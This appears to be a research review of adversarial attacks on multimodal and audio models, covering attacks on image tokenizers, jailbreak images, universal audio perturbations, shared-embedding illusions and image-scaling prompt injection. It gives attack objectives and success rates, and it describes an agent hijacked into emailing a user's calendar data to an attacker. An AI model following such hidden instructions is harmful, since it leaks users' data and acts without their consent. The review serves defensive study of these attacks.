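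In these tests, the other repairs therefore depend on a robust encoder, but a robust encoder does not make the model secure. With the web-scale encoder, LLaVA still lost 57% of its clean captioning score under the strongest attack, and with adversarial training of the other parts it lost 53%. This may be partly because the attack's budget of 8/255 was twice that used to train the projector and language model. Under the basic attack at 4/255, the model with the web-scale encoder kept 85% of its clean captioning score.

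## Attacks on discrete image tokenizers

The encoders in the hardening experiments all pass continuous vectors to the language backbone, so even a slight change to the pixels alters what the backbone receives. A discrete tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and some speech models do the same with sound. This rounding could erase small perturbations before they reach the backbone, and it interrupts the gradients that most image attacks rely on, but attackers have found ways around both obstacles.

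### How vector quantization works

A discrete tokenizer still contains an encoder, which turns the image into vectors h₁, …, h_T. Vector quantization then compares each vector with the codebook entries e₁, …, e_K and keeps only the number of the closest one:

qᵢ = the k that minimises ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖.

TiTok, a public tokenizer, turns a 256 × 256 image into 128 tokens this way. Its codebook has 8,192 entries, each a vector of 64 numbers.

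Suppose each vector is a single number and the codebook has two entries, 0 and 1, with the boundary at 0.5. Moving an embedding from 0.10 to 0.40 has no effect, because both values round to 0. Moving it from 0.48 to 0.52 flips the token, and the value passed on jumps from 0 to 1, which is 25 times the size of the attacker's change. Quantization erases some perturbations and magnifies others. If embeddings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker who could move each one by 0.05 could flip a tenth of the tokens. A real codebook has thousands of entries and many more boundaries.

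Rounding also has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where the gradient is undefined. An attacker who works backwards from the model's answer therefore gets no information about which way to change the pixels. The usual remedy is a straight-through estimator, which rounds normally when computing the answer but treats rounding as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. Developers need the same trick to train a tokenizer.

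### Attacking the vectors before they become tokens

An attacker can also avoid the rounding step by attacking the vectors that go into it. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, which they call the first systematic study of the subject. Their untargeted objective is almost the same as that of Zini and colleagues and is measured on the vectors before quantization. The attack requires the tokenizer's encoder but not the codebook, the correct answer or the language model. They compared it with attacks on the complete model, which used the correct answers and a straight-through estimator.

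Two tokenizers were tested inside larger models. UniTok can classify images by comparing them with text, as CLIP does, and it supplies the image tokens for UniTok-MLLM, a multimodal model built on LLaMA-2-7B. TiTok supplies the image tokens for FuseLIP, which processes text and image tokens together and produces a single vector used for matching.

Even at 2/255, attacks on the complete model reduced UniTok's average accuracy on three classification datasets from 84.1% to 0.0%, and FuseLIP's average on two classification and two retrieval tasks from 77.3% to 4.0%. Results of the tokenizer-only attack varied much more. Its averages in the table are calculated from the published scores for individual datasets. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories.

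| Model and task | Clean | Tokenizer-only attack, 2/255 | Complete-model attack, 2/255 | Tokenizer-only attack, 4/255 | Complete-model attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, classification (three datasets) | 84.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP-B, classification (Imagenette) | 93.6% | 70.5% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 0.0% |
| UniTok-MLLM, question answering (three datasets) | 66.9% | 39.2% | 10.0% | 34.9% | 6.4% |

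When UniTok was used as a classifier, attacks with access only to the tokenizer were nearly as effective as attacks with access to the whole model. This may be because only a small projection layer separates its tokens from the comparison with text. The other two models process the tokens with a larger network, and they still gave many correct answers under the tokenizer-only attack.

Part of the gap in question answering probably comes from how the attacks were tested. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, and accuracy under the tokenizer-only attack was still about 30% at 16/255. The complete-model attack made three attempts per question, two of them aimed at particular wrong answers ("maybe" and "word"), so a lucky guess was less likely to stay correct.

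FuseLIP often answered correctly even when an attack changed most of its tokens. In attacks that failed to fool FuseLIP-B, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an average of 118 of the 128 tokens changed at 2/255, and 126 at 4/255. Many codes probably have close neighbours that affect the rest of the model in nearly the same way. In the one-dimensional example, adding a code at 1.1 would let an attacker turn a 1 into a 1.1, which changes the token but hardly changes the value. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of damage, and a defender who monitored it would raise many false alarms.

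### Making one image's tokens resemble another's

The targeted version steers these vectors towards those of a second image. Bhagwatkar and colleagues show three examples on UniTok-MLLM, at 4/255 and with 2,000 optimisation steps. The model described a bowl of fruit as a sleeping Samoyed, a train as a panda in a zoo, and a police officer on a motorcycle as a cyclist near the Eiffel Tower. The attacker never used the language model. These examples show that the attack can work, but the paper gives no success rate for captioning.

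The researchers computed the attack through the complete model to make it write an arbitrary sentence. In one example, UniTok-MLLM captioned a street scene with an instruction to transfer money to a numbered account. Attacks on continuous encoders showed a similar division between making a model misperceive an image and controlling what it writes.

Discrete tokenizers allow one more test, because their decoders can turn tokens back into a picture. After a targeted tokenizer-only attack on UniTok, the reconstructed picture visibly overlapped with the target image, and the classifier mislabelled it. After a complete-model attack aimed at a particular label, the classifier mislabelled the perturbed image, but the reconstruction still looked like the original and received the correct label. The tokens had kept enough information for the decoder to recover the scene, so the mistake depended on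 how the classifier used them. These too are individual examples, but they suggest that the same budget of pixel changes can cause failures at different stages, depending on the attacker's choice of loss.

### Hardening the tokenizer

The defence in the same paper adapts the FARE objective to vectors before quantization. It trains only the tokenizer's encoder and leaves the codebook and the rest of the model unchanged. Quantization makes the task easier in principle, because the hardened encoder's vectors only have to be close enough to the original encoder's to round to the same codes. Training took one pass through ImageNet and used no labels.

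The table gives average scores for the original tokenizers and for versions trained against perturbations of up to 8/255. All the attacks here targeted the complete model.

| Model and tasks | Original: clean, 2/255, 4/255 | Hardened: clean, 2/255, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| UniTok, classification | 84.1, 0.0, 0.0% | 77.8, 65.1, 50.1% |
| FuseLIP-B, classification and retrieval | 77.3, 4.0, 0.6% | 72.2, 55.2, 38.3% |
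| UniTok-MLLM, question answering | 66.9, 10.0, 6.4% | 59.1, 47.1, 39.4% |

The tokenizer is a strong candidate for the component most worth repairing in these models. Replacing it raised UniTok-MLLM's accuracy at 2/255 from 10.0% to 47.1% without changing the 7-billion-parameter language model. The experiment did not include hardening the language model instead, so it does not show which repair is better.

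For a smaller TiTok classifier, the researchers compared their method, which hardens only the tokenizer, with adversarial training of the whole system. Training the whole system gave higher accuracy under attack on the training task (79.4% against 64.4%). But when they moved that tokenizer into FuseLIP, its accuracy on clean images in two retrieval tasks was only 32% and 15%, while the tokenizer hardened alone scored about 60% on both. Because different systems can share a tokenizer, a defense that suits only one use has limited value.

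TiTok versions hardened at 8/255 or more are probably less robust than the tokenizer-only attack suggests. The attack changed an average of 0.0 of their tokens, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues take as evidence of a stable encoding. But an image can influence FuseLIP only through its tokens, and complete-model attacks at the same budgets considerably reduced its accuracy. The tokens can therefore change, and the tokenizer-only attack missed the changes that matter. UniTok hardened at 12/255 also scored the same at 2/255 as at 4/255 on all six datasets under this attack. The optimiser may have become stuck near the original image, where the objective has no gradient. Complete-model attacks are a better measure of how much protection the hardening gives.

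### Quantization as a defence

The opposite view is that quantization itself makes a model secure. In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) added quantization to a LLaVA-type model with an ordinary CLIP encoder. They rounded each of the 576 patch vectors to one of 16,000 codes, and the summary vector to one of 128. Some of the 128 codes corresponded mostly to images of weapons, pornography or other prohibited content, and the model refused any image whose summary vector was rounded to one of those codes.

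Q-MLLM resisted 98.4% of jailbreak attempts on average, compared with 49.5% for LLaVA-1.5. It resisted every attempt with one kind of perturbed image, even with no limit on the perturbation, and 97.5% of attempts that used Qi and colleagues' attack. The one failure under that attack was a request that the model also answered without an image. Scores on POPE, which tests whether a model reports absent objects, fell by only about 4 to 6 points, and accuracy on a set of science questions rose.

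Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to blocked gradients. They report no attack designed to get past the quantizer, such as one with a straight-through estimator, even though they say the attacker has full access to the model and they used a gradient approximation themselves to train the codebooks. In their demonstration, the attack's loss fell for about 250 steps and then levelled off. This seems inconsistent with a complete block, so it is unclear how much gradient reached the pixels.

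They also argue that the attacker is confined to 16,000 patch codes, but they acknowledge that they did not test attacks that search without gradients. Even with only 16,000 codes to choose from at each of 576 positions, the number of possible combinations has 2,422 digits, far more than the number of possible 32-word texts in Qi and colleagues' comparison.

The two papers can both be right, because *Q-MLLM* tested jailbreaks and the tokenizer study mostly tested misperception. Quantization may well make jailbreaks harder, because the backbone receives only vectors from the codebook, which rules out some of the strange vectors that an unrestricted optimiser could exploit. However, *Q-MLLM*'s jailbreak scores combine this effect with the refusal of prohibited images, and nobody has yet shown that they would hold against an attacker who adapts to the quantizer.

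### Does early fusion remove the weak point?

An earlier experiment shows how much that adaptation matters. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, Meta's early-fusion model, which uses discrete image tokens. When they set no limit on changes to the image, a single image made Chameleon-7B give harmful answers to 72.5% of requests not used in the optimisation, compared with 2.5% without an attack.

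The 72.5% figure overstates the danger from an ordinary user, who can only upload a picture. Rando and colleagues replaced the quantizer with a small continuous network to obtain gradients, and they left that substitute in place when they measured the attack's success. In a related test with one image per request, they restored the real tokenizer. Success fell from 70.0% to zero for images made with a substitute that approximated quantization badly, and from 71.3% to 47.5% for images made with one that approximated it well.

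The images did not transfer to other models either. Images made on Chameleon-7B had no success on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, they raised the attack success rate only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while optimised text raised it to as much as 41.3%.

Chameleon is a weak basis for conclusions about current systems. *EVEv2* (2025) reports that Chameleon-7B scored 31.1 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.3. Rando and colleagues write that Chameleon also often refuses harmless requests. But it was the only open early-fusion family at the time. Most of the largest frontier models use early fusion, according to Gupta and colleagues, while outside researchers have mostly studied other kinds of model.

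Tests of newer unified models, which both interpret and generate images, mostly address questions other than tokenizer robustness. In *DeepSeek on a Trip*, Islam, Jacob Chacko and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek's Janus-Pro report objects from a chosen target image in up to 98.0% of cases. They changed the continuous output of its vision encoder, so the attack did not test a quantizer. Images computed on the 7-billion-parameter version had little effect on the 1-billion-parameter version. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) exploits the link between a model's abilities to generate and to understand images, and *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) plants backdoors during training. Neither tests whether the tokenizer withstands a perturbed image.

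FuseLIP is therefore the most recent early-fusion model with a published test of this kind, and its accuracy collapsed. UniTok-MLLM also uses discrete tokens, but it is closer to a stitched model because it starts from a pretrained language model. FuseLIP and Chameleon both depend on a separately trained tokenizer that contains its own encoder. This type of early fusion changes the processing after the encoder but leaves the encoder as a possible point of attack.

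Some models have no separate image encoder and pass image patches through a light embedding layer directly into the main network. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this design from Fuyu in 2023 to recent models that also handle video, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 uses it too. No published study appears to have tested any of these models against adversarial pixel perturbations. Nothing in the design blocks gradients, so an attacker with the weights could compute an attack through the complete model. An attack that needs less computation might target the early layers, which Harwath and colleagues found to behave like an encoder in Gemma 4. Researchers could test these attacks on a small budget, since Hugging Face's *Train Your Own Encoder-Free VLM in $100* (2026) explains how to build a small model of this type for less than $100.

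## Attacks on audio encoders and on embeddings shared by sound and images

Sound, like an image, reaches the language backbone through an encoder and a projector. It starts as a waveform, a list of air-pressure values usually scaled to between −1 and 1. Ordinary software turns the waveform into a spectrogram for the encoder. An attacker with the encoder's weights can compute gradients back to each value in the waveform.

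Audio attackers face some problems that image attackers do not. Someone who prepares a perturbation in advance does not know when the user will speak or for how long. If the attack is played through a loudspeaker, it must also survive echoes, background noise and the microphone. But an attacker can hide much of the perturbation beneath the speech, because a loud sound makes quieter sounds near it in pitch and time inaudible, an effect called masking.

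Developers also rely on a few public encoders, such as Whisper's speech encoder. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) lists captioning, search, question-answering and sound-generation systems that build on CLAP, a family of encoders that match sounds with descriptions, much as CLIP matches images with descriptions.

### One perturbation for any speaker

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct without using its language backbone, as Zini and colleagues did with vision models. They had a synthetic voice speak a command, ran the recording c through the encoder E, and looked for a single perturbation δ that would make the encoder's output for any other recording x resemble the result:

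minimise the average over x of (1/T) Σₜ [1 − cos(E(x + δ)ₜ, E(c)ₜ)], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 0.02 for every value i in the waveform.

E(c)ₜ is the encoder's vector at time step t, and T is the number of steps. Because the sum covers every time step, the perturbation has to both add the command and make the encoder's output for everything else the user says resemble its output for the padding around the command.

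"Universal" here means that one perturbation works for many recordings and speakers, though each command needs a separate one. Ziv and colleagues computed the perturbations on a collection of speech read aloud, then tested them on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections.

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style speech, three accents | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
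| Difficult read speech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second keywords | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average of the three sets | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise within the same limit never succeeded. The attack counted as successful only if the model's transcription matched the command exactly, ignoring case, punctuation, spacing and alternative spellings of "Qwen" such as "Quinn". The experiment therefore shows that the model misheard the recording, but not that it carried out a command.

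An attack on a voice assistant may succeed just by making the encoder misinterpret the audio. The user's instructions are themselves sounds, so if a question about the weather produces the same vectors as "Unlock the door", the backbone cannot distinguish it from a real order by the user. The attacker does not have to overcome any safety training. But the model should still refuse a request that it would refuse if someone spoke it aloud, and none of the three commands tests this.

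The paper calls the perturbation imperceptible, but its only evidence is the amplitude limit and a picture of a spectrogram. Nobody listened to the recordings in a controlled test. The perturbation can reach the limit, 2% of the maximum amplitude, even during pauses, when there is no speech to mask it. Ziv and colleagues themselves cite research showing that simple measures of distortion agree poorly with human judgments.

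They tested only one model, and by "transfer" they mean success on new speakers and datasets, so their warning that an attacker could exploit one open encoder across several companies' products is plausible but untested. The attack takes little compute. A thousand optimisation steps took about two minutes, so the full 30,000 would take about an hour on one GPU. A thousand steps through the complete model took seven and a half minutes, but they give no success rate for that attack, so the two can be compared only on computing time.

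In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared the success rates of two attacks on a model that answers questions about videos with sound. They altered only the sound, using one perturbation for many videos, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. Attacking the audio encoder's output made 89.1% of correct answers wrong, while lowering the probability of the correct answer through the complete model made 10.3% wrong. An attacker with the complete model could in principle use any perturbation that an encoder-only attack finds, so the gap probably means the encoder's output is an easier target for the optimiser.

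The encoder perturbation was also less universal than Ziv and colleagues' results might suggest. It changed only 12.9% of answers about musical performances, while a new perturbation that Hussain and colleagues computed on recordings of such performances changed 89.1%.

### Recordings that people and models understand differently

An attacker with the complete model's weights can make it give harmful answers as well as misrecognise speech. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes WhisperInject, an attack optimised through the whole model. It made five open audio models give harmful answers to a recording of "How's the weather today?" The average success rate was 46–75% on one set of harmful goals and 71–81% on another, depending on which of three automatic judges scored the answers.

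Five people listened to 66 of the altered clips without being told what to expect, and identified the words correctly all 330 times. Someone checking these recordings by ear would therefore have heard only small talk. Other human raters judged 78.3% of the models' answers harmful.

The clips contained only two phrases, and the paper acknowledges that listeners may have learned to recognise them. The test also measured whether people could understand the words, which they can often do through a lot of noise. WhisperInject's amplitude limit was ten times the one Ziv and colleagues used, and the paper says the distortion may be noticeable. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognisers, tested directly whether listeners could hear a difference. They judged 86% of pairs of clean and altered clips indistinguishable.

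In WhisperInject the attacker controls everything the model receives. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a third party who can alter only a recording that the user later asks about. This attack succeeded 79–96% of the time on average across 13 models, with user requests it had not seen during optimisation. It also made voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorised actions, such as emailing out a user's information. The 13 models included some that take in continuous vectors, some that use discrete tokens and some that combine the two, so none of these designs prevented the attack. Both studies optimised their attacks with gradients through the whole model, so neither separates the encoder's contribution from the backbone's.

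### From a public encoder to someone else's system

Torp and colleagues tested whether attacks computed on a public encoder also work on systems that other people built with it, a question Ziv and colleagues left open. They used four public CLAP encoders to compute small perturbations that make one sound resemble another, then gave the altered recordings to five systems they had never queried. The table gives a standard automatic score for how closely each system's captions matched the meaning of the attacker's chosen caption.

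| System | Its CLAP encoder | Unaltered sound | Small perturbation | Newly generated sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCLAP | Public, unchanged | 0.220 | 0.610 | 0.620 |
| ClapCap | Public, unchanged | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.375 |
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Public, unchanged | 0.185 | 0.280 | 0.471 |
| Pengi | Public, then fine-tuned | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.348 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Trained independently | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.339 |

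For comparison, EnCLAP's captions for unaltered recordings score 0.650 against the true captions. The small perturbation steered EnCLAP almost that well but had little effect on the other systems' captions, even when those systems used one of the attacked encoders unchanged. As with CLIP, an attack can do different amounts of damage to systems that share an encoder. ClapCap and Audio Flamingo 1 use the same one, and the attack reduced the quality of ClapCap's captions by 21% and of Audio Flamingo 1's by 47%.

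The perturbations were better at causing errors than at producing a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. In a test of classifying everyday sounds, they overturned 71% of Audio Flamingo 1's correct answers, 50% of Pengi's and 18% of Audio Flamingo 2's. They had less effect on systems whose encoders were less closely related to the attacked ones.

The last column of the table comes from a less restricted attack. The attacker uses a sound generator to make new recordings of a category such as gunshots, rather than altering an existing recording, and guides the generator towards recordings that CLAP encodes as something else. These recordings worked on every system, including the one with an independently trained encoder. However, the check that they still sounded like the original category used only two other audio models and no human listeners, so some of the sounds may have been ambiguous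 to people as well.

Torp and colleagues did not test speech. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, computed perturbations on three speech encoders at once, including Whisper's, along with a set of simpler acoustic features. They pushed each encoder's output away from its value for the clean recording, and used masking to keep the change hard to hear. Hearing research provides a threshold Θ for each moment t and frequency f, below which the speech x should hide an added sound. If P is the perturbation's power, the attack adds this penalty to its loss:

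Σ max(0, P(δ)ₜ,f − Θ(x)ₜ,f).

Sound below the threshold costs nothing, so the optimiser moves the perturbation to places where the speech is loud.

The researchers measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. On recordings of one English speaker, the attack raised Qwen2-Audio's rate from 3.0% to 97.3%, and those of three commercial speech recognisers from 2–4% to 20–50%. Random noise of similar strength left the average for the nine recognisers tested at 3.4%. On Chinese speech, the attack raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate to 81.3%.

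Qwen2-Audio's encoder descends from Whisper, which the attackers used, so the results on commercial systems are stronger evidence of transfer. Other attacks have transferred less well, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* found that most existing attacks computed on a small Whisper model transferred poorly to recognisers with a different architecture. Zhang, Mi and colleagues' attack probably transferred better because they computed it on several encoders, which also helped with images. They also found some evidence that the encoders share a weakness. On 30 recordings, they isolated the single direction that the encoders' gradients had most in common. Moving along that direction alone gave a recogniser built on HuBERT, one of the three encoders, a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack.

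These perturbations garble speech but don't replace it with words the attacker chose. They also did less harm on questions about a recording, where the average quality score of four models fell from 7.58 to 5.48.

### Speech tokenizers

Some speech models round the encoder's vectors to entries in a codebook, as UniTok does with images. Zhang, Mi and colleagues' attack changed 99.88% of the tokens from one such tokenizer, S3Tokenizer, partly because its encoder was one of the three the attack targeted. Random noise with the same energy changed 56.12%. Counting changed tokens seems to exaggerate the damage to speech, as it did for FuseLIP, because the same random noise raised the HuBERT recogniser's word error rate to only about 10%.

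A better test is whether a language model can still use the tokenizer's output. The researchers trained a small language model to recognise spoken commands from clean recordings, then tested it on altered ones. These are its scores out of 100:

| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, before rounding | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
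| StableToken, after rounding | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
| ROSETok, trained with random noise | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, also trained on attacked speech | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

Rounding did not protect StableToken, whose score fell by 64% when the language model received unrounded vectors and by 69% when it received rounded ones. The researchers tested all the other tokenizers only with unrounded vectors, so the paper provides less evidence about discrete tokens than readers would expect from its title. StableToken's developers designed it to resist noise, and it did, but this gave little protection against a deliberate attack.

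The scores for ROSETok, the researchers' own hardened tokenizer, may overstate its robustness. The attacker computed the perturbations on other encoders, and the researchers trained the final version of ROSETok on examples of the same attack. An attacker who had ROSETok's weights and targeted it directly might do considerably better.

The coarseness of the rounding may also matter. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) studied audio codecs, which compress sound into tokens in several stages, each encoding what the previous one missed. Using only the first stages may remove a perturbation but also makes speech less faithful, while adding later stages may restore both the fidelity and the perturbation. According to the paper, attacks that use a common approximation for the gradient of rounding can make these defences look stronger than they are, because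 the approximation guides the optimiser poorly.

### Loudspeakers, microphones and compressed calls

Torp and colleagues played their recordings through a $250 loudspeaker on a noisy Hollywood street and inside a car, and re-recorded them with an iPhone. The generated sounds made Audio Flamingo 2 choose the attacker's category 18–19% of the time, and the small perturbations did so 1–12% of the time. The two datasets have 50 and 10 categories, so random guessing would pick the target about 2% and 10% of the time. The small perturbations may therefore have worked no better than chance.

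An attacker who has the target model's weights can do far better than one who relies on transfer. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that its real-world attack made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen" every time, even when the model had instructions to ignore background noise.

Phone calls and voice messages present attackers with another obstacle, because the software compresses the sound before a model receives it. Compression discards detail that people hardly notice, and ordinary perturbations consist mostly of such detail. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) perturbed the internal vectors of a neural audio codec and decoded the result into a sound file. This put 88% of the perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, where compression preserves the most detail. Averaged over three models and several scenarios,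 the attack produced the chosen text 85.5% of the time after moderate compression with Opus, a format common in internet calls. Perturbing the waveform directly never succeeded more than 26% of the time, although the researchers had optimised that attack to survive the same compression. Both attacks used gradients through the complete target model.

### One space for sound, images and text

Some encoders place different kinds of input in a shared space. ImageBind, for example, maps a photograph of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of barking to vectors that point in similar directions. A program can then label a photograph, or find a sound to go with it, by choosing the label or sound whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's.

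In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) perturbed an image or a sound until its vector pointed in nearly the same direction as that of an unrelated text. Their attack minimises 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(y)), where x is the image or sound, δ is the perturbation, y is the text, and each E is the encoder for that kind of input.

An example with three-number vectors shows how the error spreads. Suppose the text "apple" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "siren" has (0, 1, 0). A recording of someone biting an apple has (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a recording of a siren has (0, 0.6, 0.8). A photograph of an apple starts at (0.30, 0.10, 0.95), and the attack moves it to (0.10, 0.95, 0.30). All of these vectors have a length of about 1, so multiplying any two number by number and adding the results gives their cosine.

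| Compared with | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Text "apple" | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Text "siren" | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Sound of biting an apple | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Sound of a siren | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A labelling program now labels the photograph a siren. A program that searches for matching sounds also returns the siren, although the attacker used only the text and no sound. Both programs receive only the vector. If the altered photograph had exactly the same vector as the text, any program that reads these vectors, even one written after the attack, would treat the two identically.

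The example also reflects a weakness that Zhang, Jha and colleagues measured in real encoders. In ImageBind, the cosine similarity between a photograph and its correct label averaged 0.29. That is enough for labelling because wrong labels score lower, but an attacker can make a photograph much more similar to a wrong label. A perturbation of 16/255 raised photographs' similarity to the attacker's label to 0.96, and all of them received that label. With a perturbation of 1/255, 93% did.

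Attacks on sound labels also succeeded in every case once the budget was large enough. But for ImageBind, the researchers altered the spectrogram rather than the waveform, so the result does not show that someone could make the same change in a playable recording.

In practice the two vectors are only close, and some tasks require a closer match than others. In one experiment, the attacker could query ImageBind but did not have its weights, and stopped as soon as the label changed. The average cosine similarity was 0.26, and 98% of the images received the wrong label. But when an image generator was given the same vectors, a classifier ranked the attacker's label first for none of the resulting pictures. After more queries, the similarity rose to 0.37, and the classifier ranked that label first for 38% of the pictures. Labelling only requires the target to score higher than the other labels,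 whereas a generator uses the whole vector. A language model that takes such a vector as input is probably more like the generator.

How well the attack transferred depended on how the encoders were related. Images computed on a public CLIP encoder with a Vision Transformer architecture fooled ImageBind, which was built from an encoder of that type, 100% of the time, but fooled AudioCLIP, which was built from a different type of CLIP encoder, only 1% of the time. Computing the images on both types together raised the AudioCLIP rate to 90% and kept the ImageBind rate at 100%. However, the AudioCLIP figures are for a partly trained version, and the images did not transfer to the finished one. Only 3% of the images worked directly against Amazon's commercial Titan encoder. This rose to 42% when they were used as starting points for a search that took about 18,000 queries per image and cost roughly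 a dollar.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that uses a generative model to produce several cleaned-up versions of each input, then combines the results. They report that it reduces the attack's success on ImageBind to near zero. Such a result also has to hold against an attacker who prepares for the defence. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that a simpler defence, JPEG compression, cut the success of their images on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but success rose to 88% when they accounted for the compression while optimising the images.

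## Instructions that appear only after an image is downscaled

Many services shrink large images before the encoder receives them, using ordinary software with no neural network. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits presented images it had made that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once a service has shrunk them.

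### The calendar theft

The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, an AI agent from Google that runs in a terminal. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that lets software act in a user's other accounts, such as email and calendars. They kept Zapier's default configuration, which marked the connection as trusted, so Gemini CLI carried out every Zapier action without asking the user.

The user then gave Gemini CLI an apparently harmless image. The model received a smaller copy, which the terminal did not display. It read the instructions in that copy and used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

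Trail of Bits also got image-scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web interface, the Gemini API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's developer platform Vertex AI Studio, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displays the full-size image, but the model receives the smaller one, so even a careful user won't see the hidden instructions on the screen.

These were demonstrations, and Trail of Bits gave no success rates. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates of 87% and 91% for two versions of a related attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This evidence is weak because the tests used only 20 images and the paper's abstract gives a different figure, 84.5%.

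### How shrinking can change a picture

Attacks on image scaling are older than multimodal chatbots. Xiao and colleagues introduced them in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) and used them to fool cloud image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues at TU Braunschweig traced the attacks' success to aliasing, an error that arises when software samples a detailed pattern at too few points.

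Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 1,792 × 1,792 pixels to 448 × 448, a factor of four in each direction. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each block of 16 and discards the other 15, which have no effect on the result. If the kept pixels are all white and the rest are black, an almost entirely black picture becomes entirely white.

Under the sampling theorem, downscaling software can reproduce a pattern only if it samples the pattern at least twice per repetition. If it keeps every fourth pixel, it can reproduce stripes that repeat every eight pixels or more, but finer stripes turn into a different pattern or vanish.

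Other methods average several pixels. Bilinear scaling, in its basic form, uses the nearest two in each direction and gives more weight to the closer one. Bicubic scaling uses the nearest four in each direction, with weights that follow a cubic curve. Quiring and colleagues derived an upper bound on the share of pixels, r, that can affect the result. For a picture that shrinks by the same factor β in both directions, and a method that averages over a window σ pixels wide, the bound is:

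r ≤ σ² / β².

The table applies this formula to two shrinking factors. A share above 1 simply means that the windows overlap and every pixel counts.

| Method | Window width σ | Largest share used, β = 4 | Largest share used, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | All, with unequal weights | 1/4 |
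| Bilinear, window grows with β | 2β | All, with unequal weights | All, with unequal weights |
| Area | β | All, equally | All, equally |

An attacker can raise β by uploading a larger image. Bicubic scaling by a factor of four uses every pixel, but the minority near the centre of each window have most of the influence on the result.

The last two rows show antialiasing, in which the software widens the window as the picture shrinks, so fine patterns average out instead of turning into something else. With area scaling, the black picture with scattered white pixels becomes a very dark grey, which is roughly how it looks from a distance. In the versions Quiring and colleagues examined, the image library Pillow widened the window for bilinear and bicubic scaling, while OpenCV and TensorFlow kept it fixed.

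Antialiasing protects users mainly by making the manipulation visible. Quiring and colleagues hid one photograph inside another and asked 36 people what they saw at full size. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, people missed most of the hidden pictures once the shrinking factor exceeded five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, participants always noticed them. When the researchers limited the changes to make the attack on Pillow less visible, its success rate fell to 0% for bilinear scaling and 0.83% for bicubic. Against area scaling, an attacker could still produce any small picture, but only by overwriting most of the large one.

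Quiring and colleagues also proposed a defence for software that has to keep using a vulnerable scaling method. Before the image is shrunk, the defence replaces each pixel that the scaler will use with the median of its neighbours. This stopped every existing attack, and the classifier still recognised about 99% of unaltered images correctly. Attackers who knew about the defence had to change so much of the image that people usually noticed. They call such success rare among machine-learning defences and attribute it to scaling algorithms being short formulas that researchers can analyse completely.

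### Text that survives averaging

Even a scaler that is secure in this sense can change the meaning of a picture. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies images in which words form a coarse pattern within a busy texture such as foliage or woven cloth. Shrinking removes the fine texture and leaves the coarse pattern, so the words become easier to read. This effect does not depend on aliasing, and averaging does not prevent it. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, area scaling lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%, and a median filter did no better.

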